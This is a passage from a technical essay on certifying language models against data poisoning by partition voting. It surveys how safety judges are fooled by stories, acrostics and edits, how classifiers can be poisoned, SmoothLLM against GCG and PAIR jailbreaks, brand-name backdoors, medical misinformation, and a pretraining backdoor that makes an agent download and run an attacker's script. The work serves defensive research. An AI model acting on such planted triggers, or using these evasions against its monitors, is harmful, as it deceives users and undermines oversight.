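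Mistakes are likely to cluster in this way because the same classifier labels all the answers, and the answers resemble one another. A deterministic classifier gives identical texts the same label, and often does the same for near-identical texts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same mistakes if they share a developer or a base architecture, as the base models of Ghitu and Wicker do.

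Even models with different origins can write similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models each answer open-ended prompts 50 times. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas still passed the original paper's similarity threshold. This objection matters less for a certificate than for claims about creativity, because the base models always answer the same prompt.

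The prompt can also determine the form of the answers. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on Chinese questions and answers, and all seven missed most of the unsafe answers written as acrostics, in which the first letters or characters of the lines spell out a message. If a user asks for an acrostic, hundreds of unpoisoned models may write one, and the classifier may mislabel most of them even if its average accuracy on ordinary answers is high.

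### A different judge for each model

The defender could give each base model its own judge, so that one judge's errors would affect only one vote. This would help only if the judges made different mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used nine models from seven families to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

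Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten open-model judges choosing the better of two answers. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Ten judges count for about 3.5. By the same formula, even 500 judges with that correlation would count for fewer than five.

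Three more accurate judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a dataset about safety, the correlation was 0.60. Labelling single answers as harmful is a different task, so the exact figures may not apply to it. The effective number measures only how much independent information the votes contain, and does not give a limit on m.

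The defender can put an upper limit on m for one prompt by having people read some of the answers. Suppose they read 59 of the 480 supposedly harmless answers, chosen at random, and find no harmful ones. If 24 or more of the 480 were harmful, the chance of missing them all would be below 5%. The defender can therefore say with 95% confidence that m is at most 23, and claim a radius of 206. This works for a prompt the defender can examine in advance, but it is too slow when a user is waiting for an answer.

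## When the classifier itself is fooled, shifted or poisoned

If nobody can read the answers to a prompt in time, the defender has to rely on error rates measured earlier, on other answers. A change of writing style is enough to alter those rates. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open safety judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful according to the majority of three annotators. They then had a language model rewrite each answer as a list, a news report or a story. People who labelled the new versions agreed with the old labels at least 99% of the time, but some of the judges changed their verdicts, most often on stories:

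| Judge | Harmful answers passed, original | As stories | Harmless answers flagged, original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, had the largest rise in misses, from 6 of the original answers to 18 of the 50 harmful stories. The lowest rates are imprecise because there were so few answers. WildGuard's 2% is a single missed answer, and its true rate could be as high as 9%.

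The earlier smoothing example, where a classifier labelled 60% of answers harmless although only 25% were, used ShieldGemma's rates on the original answers. On stories, ShieldGemma's errors could reverse the result of a vote. Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions in the form of a story, and all 500 base models comply. If ShieldGemma labelled 70% of the answers harmless, "harmless" would win by 350 to 150, with a radius of 99, even without any poisoning.

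Eiras and colleagues also edited answers to mislead the judges while leaving the harmful content in place. Two kinds of edit made WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, pass every harmful answer. The HarmBench classifier missed only 12% of harmful answers after one kind of edit, but 24% after the other and 94% after a more extreme version of that second kind. Such answers don't weaken the certificate if only poisoned base models write them. But if a user's prompt can make every base model write them, all the votes can be wrong.

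### Accuracy on answers that a judge has already flagged

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that judges did little better than chance. They collected four models' answers to 100 harmful requests, some sent directly and some through jailbreak attacks, and compared four judges' verdicts with human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right on average 57% of the time according to the paper's text, or 53% according to a figure caption.

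Accuracy depended on the model as well as the attack. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A different threshold would not have helped much. One judge, JailJudge, scored a random harmful answer from Llama above a random harmless one with probability between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 0.5.

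The paper's abstract also gives 6,642 human labels, while its introduction gives 6,442. The first figure is probably right, because the two batches of labels (2,370 and 4,272) add up to it, as do the 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers. The percentages printed for harmful and harmless answers are swapped, and about 22% were harmful, not 78%.

These results come from an unusual selection of answers. To save labelling effort, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only the answers that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had flagged. Every harmless answer in the set had therefore already misled one judge, and the set contains few of the plain refusals that most judges recognise. A judge that is right on half of 1,000 flagged answers and on all of 9,000 plain refusals would be 95% accurate overall, which is close to what Eiras and colleagues measured for the best judges.

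This selection also prevents the study from measuring missed harm in general, because no annotator saw the harmful answers that StrongREJECT had passed. A false negative rate calculated from the flagged answers would probably be too low, since judges tend to miss the same harmful answers. When all the other judges got an answer wrong, the remaining judge usually did too, and for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously on incorrect verdicts.

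### Error rates in newer audits

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) is a better source for missed harm, and describes no filtering of this kind. The researchers compared an ensemble of language-model judges with human labels on 859 answers to jailbreak prompts. The ensemble passed 16.4% of the harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. It might do worse on new answers, because the researchers used the same labels to choose it. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 answers, and one person labelled the rest.

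The false alarms shrink the certified radius. If 500 base models all gave harmless answers and the ensemble flagged 37.9% of those answers, "harmless" would win by only about 310 votes to 190, and the radius would be 59 instead of 249.

Judges can do far worse outside the conditions their developers had in mind. *Who Judges the Judges?*, the Chinese benchmark in which seven judges missed most acrostics, has 35,508 answers to harmful queries disguised in 21 ways. It reports that, across all the answers, the judges missed 36% to 77% of the unsafe ones and flagged 3% to 69% of the safe ones. WildGuard, which had missed 2% in the English test, missed 77%. The language, the prompts and the safety policy all differed between the two tests, so the change can't be attributed to any one of them.

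Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which other models produced and experts checked on a sample. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a classifier for users' requests, attributes most of that classifier's apparent misses to mislabelled benchmark examples.

Average scores don't show these differences, so a defender who uses them to choose a judge would not learn how it handles stories or acrostics. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), for example, compared guard models by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts flagged. The top four scored between 82.75 and 84.91, and WildGuard was less than 0.1 points behind the leader.

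A narrower question can be easier to judge. *INFUSE* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if an agent had obeyed instructions hidden in the material it was reading. A committee of judges found 95% of the cases people had identified, while GPT-4o-mini alone found 60%. The test over-represented cases where judges disagreed, so a single judge may do better on ordinary ones. The paper also warns that comparing judges only with one another would not reveal a bias they all share.

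Tone has less effect on some current judges. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 600 answers. Changes of tone that added no new claim reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, but at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges. Some other additions had a much larger effect. The most effective reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, but only 1.7% when the same model had stricter grading instructions.

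Running a judge several times does not remove errors like these. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their test, Llama Guard 4 made nearly all of the same errors again. Other judges were inconsistent on identical input. DeepSeek-Chat, at a temperature of zero, gave differing verdicts on 4.8% of answers when asked three times, which breaks the requirement that the classifier be deterministic. At that rate, about 24 of 500 votes would be unreliable. A defender should therefore run the judge on hardware and software they control and check that repeated runs agree.

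### A judge that reads the prompt instead of the answer

A classifier needs the prompt to interpret an answer such as "Yes, that would work", but it can learn to rely on the prompt alone. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard trained on 478,532 answers. About 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training without using the answer. On matched pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right.

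In a partition vote, all 500 base models answer the same prompt, so a judge that looked only at the prompt would give every answer the same verdict. The formula would then return a radius of 249 regardless of what the models had written. A defender can check for this fault before deployment by giving the judge harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts.

Lenin and colleagues trained the guard further on 106,043 answers designed around its mistakes, then averaged the weights of the old and new versions. The guard's mean F1 on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and it raised 38% fewer false alarms.

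### One poisoned classifier behind every vote

An attacker can also cause errors by poisoning the classifier's own training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that poisoning 1% of a safety classifier's training set can make it misclassify up to 100% of chosen harmless inputs and up to 96% of harmful ones. That classifier reads users' requests, so the exact figures may not apply to one that reads answers.

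The vote certificate gives no protection against such an attack. Let D be the data used to train the base models and C the data used to train the classifier. For a prompt x, the vote from shard i is

vote_i = h(f_i(x)),

where f_i is the base model trained on shard i of D, and h is the classifier trained on C. Changing one example in D can affect only one f_i and therefore one vote. Changing one example in C can affect h, which appears in all S votes.

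Suppose 500 unpoisoned models all write a harmful answer. A clean classifier would label all 500 answers "harmful". If poisoning makes the classifier label them "harmless", the vote is 500 to 0 for "harmless" and the formula gives a radius of 249. But the radius against changes to C is 0, because the proof doesn't rule out that a single poisoned example reversed every vote.

Ghitu and Wicker's alignment certificates cover only changes in the preference data, so if a defender adds a trained judge, the certificates do not cover changes in the judge's training data.

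The three repairs below are derivations from Levine and Feizi's proof, not published results.

### Repair by trusted data

The simplest fix is to train the classifier on data that no attacker could have influenced, then freeze it. Only D can then change, so the original formula applies. But the guarantee then depends on C being clean, which we cannot verify from the votes.

Everything else that shaped the classifier must also be trustworthy, including the pretrained model it started from. Lenin and colleagues, for example, used other language models to write their English training answers. This avoids collecting answers from strangers, but a defender then has to trust those models.

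A list of forbidden or expected phrases has no training data to poison, but it can be too inaccurate to use. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword rule and a GPT-4 judge each missed 13.2% of the harmful answers in a set of 100. The keyword rule also flagged 53.2% of the harmless ones, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. With a false positive rate above one half, a majority vote over even 500 harmless answers would usually label them harmful.

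Freezing a classifier also prevents the defender from adapting it when the answers change. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which certifies the precision of classifiers that may decline to decide, states that its guarantees apply only to the distribution used to certify them. In one test, the inputs looked the same but the correct labels for some had changed. New labels restored most of the lost precision, but the classifier then declined about half of the inputs it had previously decided. A defender who retrains on new labels must also protect those labels from poisoning.

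Giving a frozen judge new instructions cannot always replace retraining it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that judges largely kept applying their own standard of safety even when told to use a different one. Stricter instructions did help in Zhou and colleagues' test, but those were instructions to ignore tone, not to adopt a new standard of safety.

### Repair by a separate classifier for each shard

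If the defender cannot trust C, they can split it in the same way as D. A hash assigns every labelled example for the classifier to one of the S shards. The defender trains one base model and one classifier on each shard, and each classifier reads only the answer from its own shard's model. Vote i becomes

vote_i = h_i(f_i(x)).

Training both models, generating the answer and classifying it now form a single deterministic function of one shard. Each change to either dataset can affect only one vote, so the original condition, 2v − S ≥ 2k + 1, applies again, with k counting the changes to both datasets together. An 18 to 2 vote still has a radius of 7, which covers, for instance, four poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data and three in the classifier data.

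If the same example can enter both datasets, hashing its text the same way for both gives it the same shard number in each. Otherwise, it could go to shard 3 as fine-tuning data and shard 11 as classifier data, and one insertion could change two votes. Any pretrained model that the classifiers share must also be clean, as with the base models.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each classifier learns from only a fraction of the labels. HaloGuard 2.0's English training set has 584,575 answers, which gives about 29,000 per shard with 20 shards but fewer than 1,200 with 500. Less accurate classifiers would disagree more often, which would reduce the radius. If all 500 answers were harmless and each classifier flagged 12% of harmless answers, the rate Eiras and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 3, the vote would be about 440 to 60 and the radius 189. If each flagged 30%, the vote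 would be about 350 to 150 and the radius 99.

Classifiers that share a starting model would also still share many errors, so the defender has to allow for misread votes as before.

### Repair by a certified classifier

The defender can instead keep one classifier for all the answers if it has a poisoning certificate of its own. For each answer i, this certificate gives a radius r_i, the largest number of changes to C that provably cannot alter the classifier's verdict on that text. Let r be the lowest of these values over the S answers, and let R be the radius of the vote calculated as if the classifier were fixed. The combined certificate is then

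min(R, r).

To see why, suppose an attacker makes at most this many changes in total. At most r of them are in C, so the clean classifier would give each of the S observed answers the same verdict. At most R are in D, so at most R base models would have given a different answer without the attack. However the clean classifier labeled those new answers, at most R votes would differ, too few to change the majority. This also holds if the two datasets share examples, because k changes still affect at most k examples in each dataset.

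Taking the lowest r_i is safe but often too strict, because overturning the classifier's verdict on one answer changes only one vote. If no example enters both datasets, the defender can get a better bound by counting. Let n(j) be the number of winning votes with r_i below j. An attacker who makes j changes to C and k − j to D can overturn at most n(j) + k − j winning votes. The verdict is certified against k changes if

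n(j) + k − j ≤ R for every j from 0 to k.

Suppose twenty models vote 18 to 2 for "harmless", so R is 7. The table shows how the two rules compare for different classifier radii on the 18 winning answers:

| Classifier radii | Smaller of R and r | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 7 | 7 |
| One is 2, the rest 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Five are 2, the rest 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Eight are 2, the rest 12 | 2 | 2 |

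The two losing answers also have a radius of 12. With one weak answer, the attacker gains nothing by targeting the classifier, because three changes to C overturn only one vote, while three changes to D can overturn three. With eight weak answers, the same three changes to C might overturn all eight votes.

A defender could build such a classifier by partition voting, with many small classifiers trained on separate parts of C. The classifier that Huang and colleagues attacked had 6,000 training examples, so 1% poisoning is 60 examples. To certify the verdict on one answer against 60 insertions, the defender would need at least 121 small classifiers that all agree, each trained on about 50 examples. With 500 base models, each prompt would need 60,500 classifications, compared with 500 for either of the other repairs.

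TextGuard's certificate cannot supply r_i, because it counts trigger words, not poisoned examples.

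## SmoothLLM and the choice of which answer to show

Even with a reliable classifier, a vote produces only a yes/no verdict, and the defender still has to choose which answer to show the user. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) offers one rule for choosing. It protects a single model from jailbreak prompts, so it involves no shards or poisoned training data, but a defender could also use its rule after a partition vote.

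### How SmoothLLM works

Some jailbreaks consist of a harmful request followed by a string of odd characters that makes the model comply. An attack called GCG finds such strings by automated search. Robey and colleagues noticed that changing a tenth of the characters in these strings could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM exploits this in five steps.

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and changes a random share of the characters in each.
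2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge marks each answer as jailbroken or not.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbroken, the verdict is "jailbroken". Otherwise it is "not jailbroken".
5. The user receives an answer chosen at random from those that match the verdict.

The last step applies to both verdicts. If six of ten answers are jailbroken, the user gets one of those six, although four acceptable answers were available. This makes more sense given the judge that Robey and colleagues used for GCG, which counted an answer as jailbroken unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Even a helpful answer to a harmless question counted as jailbroken. SmoothLLM would have withheld nearly everything useful if it had withheld every "jailbroken" answer.

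### The guarantee and its assumption

Let α be the probability that the model's answer to one altered copy is not jailbroken. The released answer is not jailbroken if at least half of the N answers pass, which has probability

sum over t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t),

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attacker's string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if k or more of the string's characters change and works otherwise. (Here k counts characters, not training examples.) Their average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. If k is 8, the formula gives an α of about 80%, and using ten copies raises the probability of a safe answer to about 99%.

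Voting helps only if most altered copies defeat the attack. If α is 30%, voting over ten copies gives a safe answer just 15% of the time, so the user would be better off with the answer to a single altered copy.

### How SmoothLLM has fared

The assumption that an attack always fails after k character changes turned out to be too strict. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that GCG's success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. On Llama 2, their fitted curve levelled off at about 1.3% instead of reaching zero. Their revised certificate allows the attack to succeed with some small probability even after k changes. The defender has to estimate that probability from known attacks, so the guarantee may not hold for new ones.

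Jailbreaks in ordinary language are a bigger problem because they contain no fragile string. Robey and colleagues tested one such attack, PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, an open chat model, and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. Robey and colleagues described SmoothLLM's robustness as state of the art in the abstract of the June 2024 revision, but claimed only "improved robustness" in the abstract of the journal version (Robey et al., 2025).

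*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) tested 100 jailbreak prompts, such as role-plays, on six recent open models. The prompts worked in about 80 of 600 attempts (13.3%) without SmoothLLM and 91 of 600 (15.2%) with it, a difference that could easily be chance. On Phi-4, the rate rose from 24% to 38%, but this was the largest increase among 30 comparisons, so it is weak evidence that SmoothLLM does harm. The study gives no sign that SmoothLLM helps against such prompts.

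Later methods alter the prompt differently. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues) replaces the character changes with paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites. In Pratap and colleagues' test, the jailbreaks still worked against this defense 16.0% of the time, presumably because a faithful paraphrase preserves the role-play in a prompt. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* instead limits its guarantee to a stated set of prompt changes, measured by how many tokens change and how far their embeddings move.

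### The same release rule with poisoned models

SmoothLLM gets all its answers from one model, whereas partition voting gets each answer from a different model, and some of those models may be poisoned. The calculations below apply SmoothLLM's release rule to partition voting. They are derivations, not published results.

Suppose 500 base models receive a harmless question, and 480 answer it while 20 refuse. The verdict "answer" has a radius of 229. Now suppose that 25 of the 480 are poisoned. They vote with the majority, but what they write serves the attacker, for instance by recommending a particular product. A random choice among the agreeing answers shows a poisoned model's text with probability 25/480, or 5.2%. Over 100 independent queries with the same split, the probability that this happens at least once is

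1 − (455/480)^100 ≈ 99.5%.

It passes one half by the thirteenth query.

A large radius does not prevent this. The verdict would still be certified if 229 of the 480 agreeing models were poisoned, and poisoned models would then write 48% of the released answers.

The random choice also has to be unpredictable. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the seeds for training and generation. But if the release rule also used a known seed, an attacker could work out which model would answer a particular prompt and poison only that model's shard.

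### Fixed messages and designated models

If the verdict is "refuse", the defender can discard all the answers and show a message written in advance. No base model then influences the wording, so the radius of the verdict covers the whole text. The user loses any useful advice in the original refusals, such as the suggestion to call a locksmith. This rule works only for refusals, because nobody can write the answers to all other questions in advance.

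Another option is to designate one model in advance and show its answer whenever it agrees with the verdict. If it disagrees, the defender goes down a fixed list to the next model that agrees. The table compares the rules for the example above, assuming that the same 480 models agree every time:

| Release rule | Poisoned text on one query | At least once in 100 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message (refusals only) | 0% | 0% |
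| Random agreeing model, drawn for each query | 5.2% | 99.5% |
| Designated model, from a list shuffled once after training | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Designated model that the attacker knew in advance | up to 100% | up to 100% |

Shuffling the list once does not reduce the expected number of poisoned answers, which is still about five in 100. Most defenders would never show a poisoned model's text, but an unlucky few would show it every time.

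If the attacker knows the list before poisoning the data, one example in the right shard may be enough. Seferis and colleagues describe a rule that groups answers by meaning and returns the first one stored in the largest group. They use it on answers that a single model gives for noisy images, so the order doesn't matter. If a defender applied the rule to shards and collected answers from shard 1 onwards, the attacker would know to poison the lowest-numbered shards.

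The designated model doesn't have to be one of the voters. A defender with a small, carefully checked dataset could train a separate model on it and use the vote only to decide whether to show that model's answer. They could also use a model trained on all the data, which would probably write better than one trained on a 500th of it. But every poisoned example could then influence the text.

Changing characters in the prompt makes the answers worse, which gave Robey and colleagues a similar reason to designate an answer. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed in each, Llama 2's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. They therefore propose a variant that votes on the altered copies but shows the answer to the original prompt.

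As printed, this variant cannot work, because it shows the original answer unless every altered copy produces a jailbroken one. If an attack works on the original prompt but fails on the copies, the user gets the jailbroken answer, just as without the defence. Robey and colleagues report roughly the same protection as for ordinary SmoothLLM, so their code probably uses a different condition. To avoid this, a defender has to check that the designated answer matches the verdict before showing it.

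### A release rule that compares probabilities

None of these rules limits what a poisoned model can write once the defender has chosen its answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a rule that does. It picks a random model, draws an answer from it, and calculates how likely each of the models would have been to write that answer. The defender assumes that at least s of the models are safe, without knowing which. The rule then accepts the answer with probability

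(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities).

If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after a set number of rounds it returns nothing.

Suppose at most one of three models is poisoned, so s is 2. The poisoned model writes a certain harmful text half the time, and the other two write it 0.1% of the time. Picking a model at random would show this text on about 17% of queries. Consensus sampling accepts the text 0.6% of the times it comes up, so one round shows it with probability 0.1%. In general, the probability of a harmful answer is at most the number of rounds times the average probability for the s safest models. For ten rounds in this example, the limit is 1%.

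The rule needs no classifier, and its guarantee holds for any definition of harm. But the rule works only if the safe models would often write the same text. In Kalai and colleagues' example with three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the probability of returning nothing after ten rounds is at most 35%. For long answers, the overlap can be so small that the rule almost never returns anything. Adding rounds makes an answer more likely but weakens the guarantee.

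Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on images from three sources, one of which produced pictures containing a hidden credit card number. The rule returned none of those pictures for 30 prompts, and with four rounds it always returned an image. This was an easy case because that source gave its own picture a probability of one, which made it stand out.

If the base models decode deterministically, as the partition certificate assumes, each model gives one text a probability of one and all others zero. If up to 25 of 500 models may be poisoned, the rule can release only a text that at least 26 of the 500 produce word for word. A stock refusal might meet that condition, but a long answer to a question almost certainly would not.

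Ghitu and Wicker's vote on each token also prevents any single model from writing the text, but all the models must finish voting on one token before any can start on the next. The defender would also have to run the classifier on the finished text, because text assembled this way may not match the verdict of a vote on whole answers.

### Why not simply filter one model's output?

A defender who can run a harm classifier on 500 answers could instead train a single model on all the data, run the classifier on its one answer, and show a fixed refusal if that answer fails. Every output shown would then pass the classifier, as long as the refusal is worded to pass too. Unlike the vote's guarantee, this one holds however much of the training data the attacker poisoned, and it takes one generation instead of 500. Both guarantees depend on the classifier being right.

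The filter is therefore the better choice for a defender who wants only to keep flagged text from users, because SmoothLLM is designed to release a jailbroken answer when most of the answers are jailbroken.

But a filter does not protect the decision to answer. An attacker can poison the model to refuse harmless medical questions, as Al Mamun and colleagues did, and those refusals will pass the filter. The attacker can also make the model insult anyone who asks about a certain topic. The filter blocks the insults, so the user again gets a refusal. By contrast, if the models had voted 480 to 20 to answer, an attacker limited to 229 changes could not have reversed the decision.

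Poisoning in the other direction can also get past a harm filter. Suppose a company trains its assistant not to give legal advice, and an attacker poisons it to give it. The advice may contain nothing that a harm classifier would flag. A refusal detector detects that the assistant answered, but not that it should have refused. Blocking every answer that isn't a refusal would make the assistant useless. The base models have learned from their training data which questions to refuse, and a majority vote keeps a few poisoned models from overriding the rest.

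A defender could also try another model each time the filter blocks an answer. This would keep one model's insults from leaving the user without an answer, but a poisoned model's refusal would still pass the filter and end the search. If the filter also rejected refusals, the search would continue until some model answered, so a single poisoned model could give the legal advice that the other 499 had refused to give.

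The vote and the filter can be used together, with the vote determining whether to answer and the filter checking the text that the release rule selects. The released text can still come from a poisoned model if that model votes with the majority and its answer passes the filter.

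## Harm that the predicate does not name

Suppose the filter blocks every toxic answer, the vote correctly settles whether to answer, and the classifier never makes a mistake. An attacker can still cause the user to receive a polite, fluent answer that recommends a particular car.

### Brand names planted in preference data

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of attack into a benchmark. To poison a preference pair, the attacker adds the trigger "What do you think?" to the end of the prompt and has GPT-4o-mini revise the preferred answer slightly so that it mentions a chosen term (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). The rejected answer stays the same. Preference training then teaches the model to mention the term when a prompt ends with the trigger. Ordinary users might well type the trigger by chance, so the attacker wouldn't need to enter it once the model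 is in use.

Attack success is how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned model mentions the name on triggered prompts than a model trained on clean data does. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF and tested 22 models. Averaged over the four names, success ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, success was 31 points at 7 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion.

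This is the attack that Ghitu and Wicker ran against their ensemble of twenty models, with 10% of the preference data poisoned. Their results for OLMo-1B, at the higher of two sampling temperatures, appear here beside those of PoisonBench for the same model:

| Name | One model, 3% poisoned (Fu and colleagues) | One model, 10% poisoned (Ghitu and Wicker) | Twenty models voting on each token, 10% poisoned |
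|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 0.83 | 48.9 | 5.73 |
| Trump | 2.06 | 47.0 | 1.86 |
| Starbucks | 0.44 | 37.1 | 2.97 |
| Immigration | 35.64 | 15.7 | 0.00 |

Even the easiest name to plant differs between the two single-model columns, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the training and sampling settings. The drop from one model to twenty is more consistent, appearing for every name and all three models that Ghitu and Wicker tested.

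The drop was observed for one attack and is not a certificate, because the poison reached every shard. To certify a verdict against 4,200 inserted pairs (about 10% of the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF), a defender would need at least 8,401 models that all agree, each trained on about five pairs.

The models also voted on tokens rather than on a predicate about brands. Token voting probably suppressed the name because the poisoned models put it in different places. One model might mention Tesla in its second sentence and another in its last, so the name would rarely get enough votes at any one position. A vote on the predicate "mentions Tesla" would count those mentions together, as a vote on refusal does with differently worded refusals. If each of twenty models independently mentioned Tesla on 48.9% of prompts, a majority would mention it on about 37%. An attack that always put the name in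 the same opening phrase might get through the token vote much more often.

The remaining attack was hardly a backdoor any more, because the ensemble seems to have mentioned Tesla about equally often with and without the trigger. Its rate of mentioning Tesla differed from a clean model's by 5.73 points with the trigger and 6.4 points without it, and a clean model presumably almost never mentions Tesla.

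### What one certified bit leaves open

An answer that recommends a Tesla is neither a refusal nor toxic. If all twenty models give such an answer, the vote is 20 to 0 for "complies" and 20 to 0 for "non-toxic". Both verdicts are correct, and each has a radius of 9.

Let h be the predicate classifier and b the winning verdict. The certificate guarantees that most of the base models' answers satisfy h = b for every training set within k changes of the observed one. If all twenty answers were replaced with other texts that satisfy h = b, the votes, the margin and the radius would stay the same. An ensemble that writes only advertisements would therefore get the same certificate as a clean one, provided the advertisements satisfy h = b.

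The certificate fixes only one bit, the yes/no result of the vote. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, specifying one 100-token answer takes about 1,561 bits, since log₂ 50,000 is about 15.6. Real text is far more predictable, so it takes fewer bits, but the certificate still leaves nearly everything about the answer open. An attacker with at most k changes can rewrite the answers of at most k models, and the release rule determines whether the user sees one of those answers. An attacker with more changes could rewrite every model's answer without changing the vote.

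The classifier's label is correct, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help. The gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted is a similar case, because a classifier can also label random characters as non-toxic and not a refusal.

### False medical claims

Misinformation can also be polite and helpful in tone. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues (2025), who generated 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours and used some of them to poison The Pile, a public collection of training text. In one test, they used 2,000 articles to replace one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, which increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks.

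As a remedy in that experiment, Alber and colleagues in effect introduced a new predicate by checking the models' medical statements against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. The review reports that the check had a recall of 91.9%, so it missed about 8% of the harmful answers, and a precision of 81.3%, so nearly one in five of the answers it flagged was harmless. A defender could have base models vote on this predicate, but certifying the result against 2,000 inserted articles would take at least 4,001 models that all agree, each pretrained on a separate part of the data.

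Even a predicate written to detect one known falsehood can miss it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained one group of models on the misleading posts, another on corrected versions and a third on neutral text. They then gave each model twelve prompts asking for summaries, opinions and briefings.

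In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the misleading posts said that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 claims. The models often repeated the story without the inflated number. In a further test, models still asserted the arrests after training on posts that kept the misleading wording but gave the figure as 24. A predicate such as "gives a figure above 180" would not have flagged these answers.

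Checking only the direct answer to a question can also miss effects elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu, in another experiment, trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In each game, they then asked yes/no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a choice of capital from eight cards. With 500 false statements per country, a small Qwen model still preferred the true capital on 15 of 33 direct tests. Yet the countries that passed accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice moved from the true capital to the false one used in training. Between two models trained on true statements, there were only about three such moves. Each certificate covers one prompt, so a certified correct answer to "What is the capital of France?" guarantees nothing about a later decision that depends on it.

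### Planted agent commands

For an agent, the harm may be in one line of code. Hu and colleagues poisoned an agent in pretraining, and it learned to run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and executes it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the planted command.

The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally in requests from someone who works there. Paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text worked equally well. The most effective poison was ordinary prose, such as a note on a software change that mentioned the command as a routine installation step. On the 4-billion-parameter agent, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of triggered prompts with prose as the poison and 3.2% with example conversations. The prose version succeeded less often on smaller agents, at 51.9% for 1.7 billion parameters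 and 13.1% for 0.6 billion. On a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned agents never issued the command and performed about as well as clean ones.

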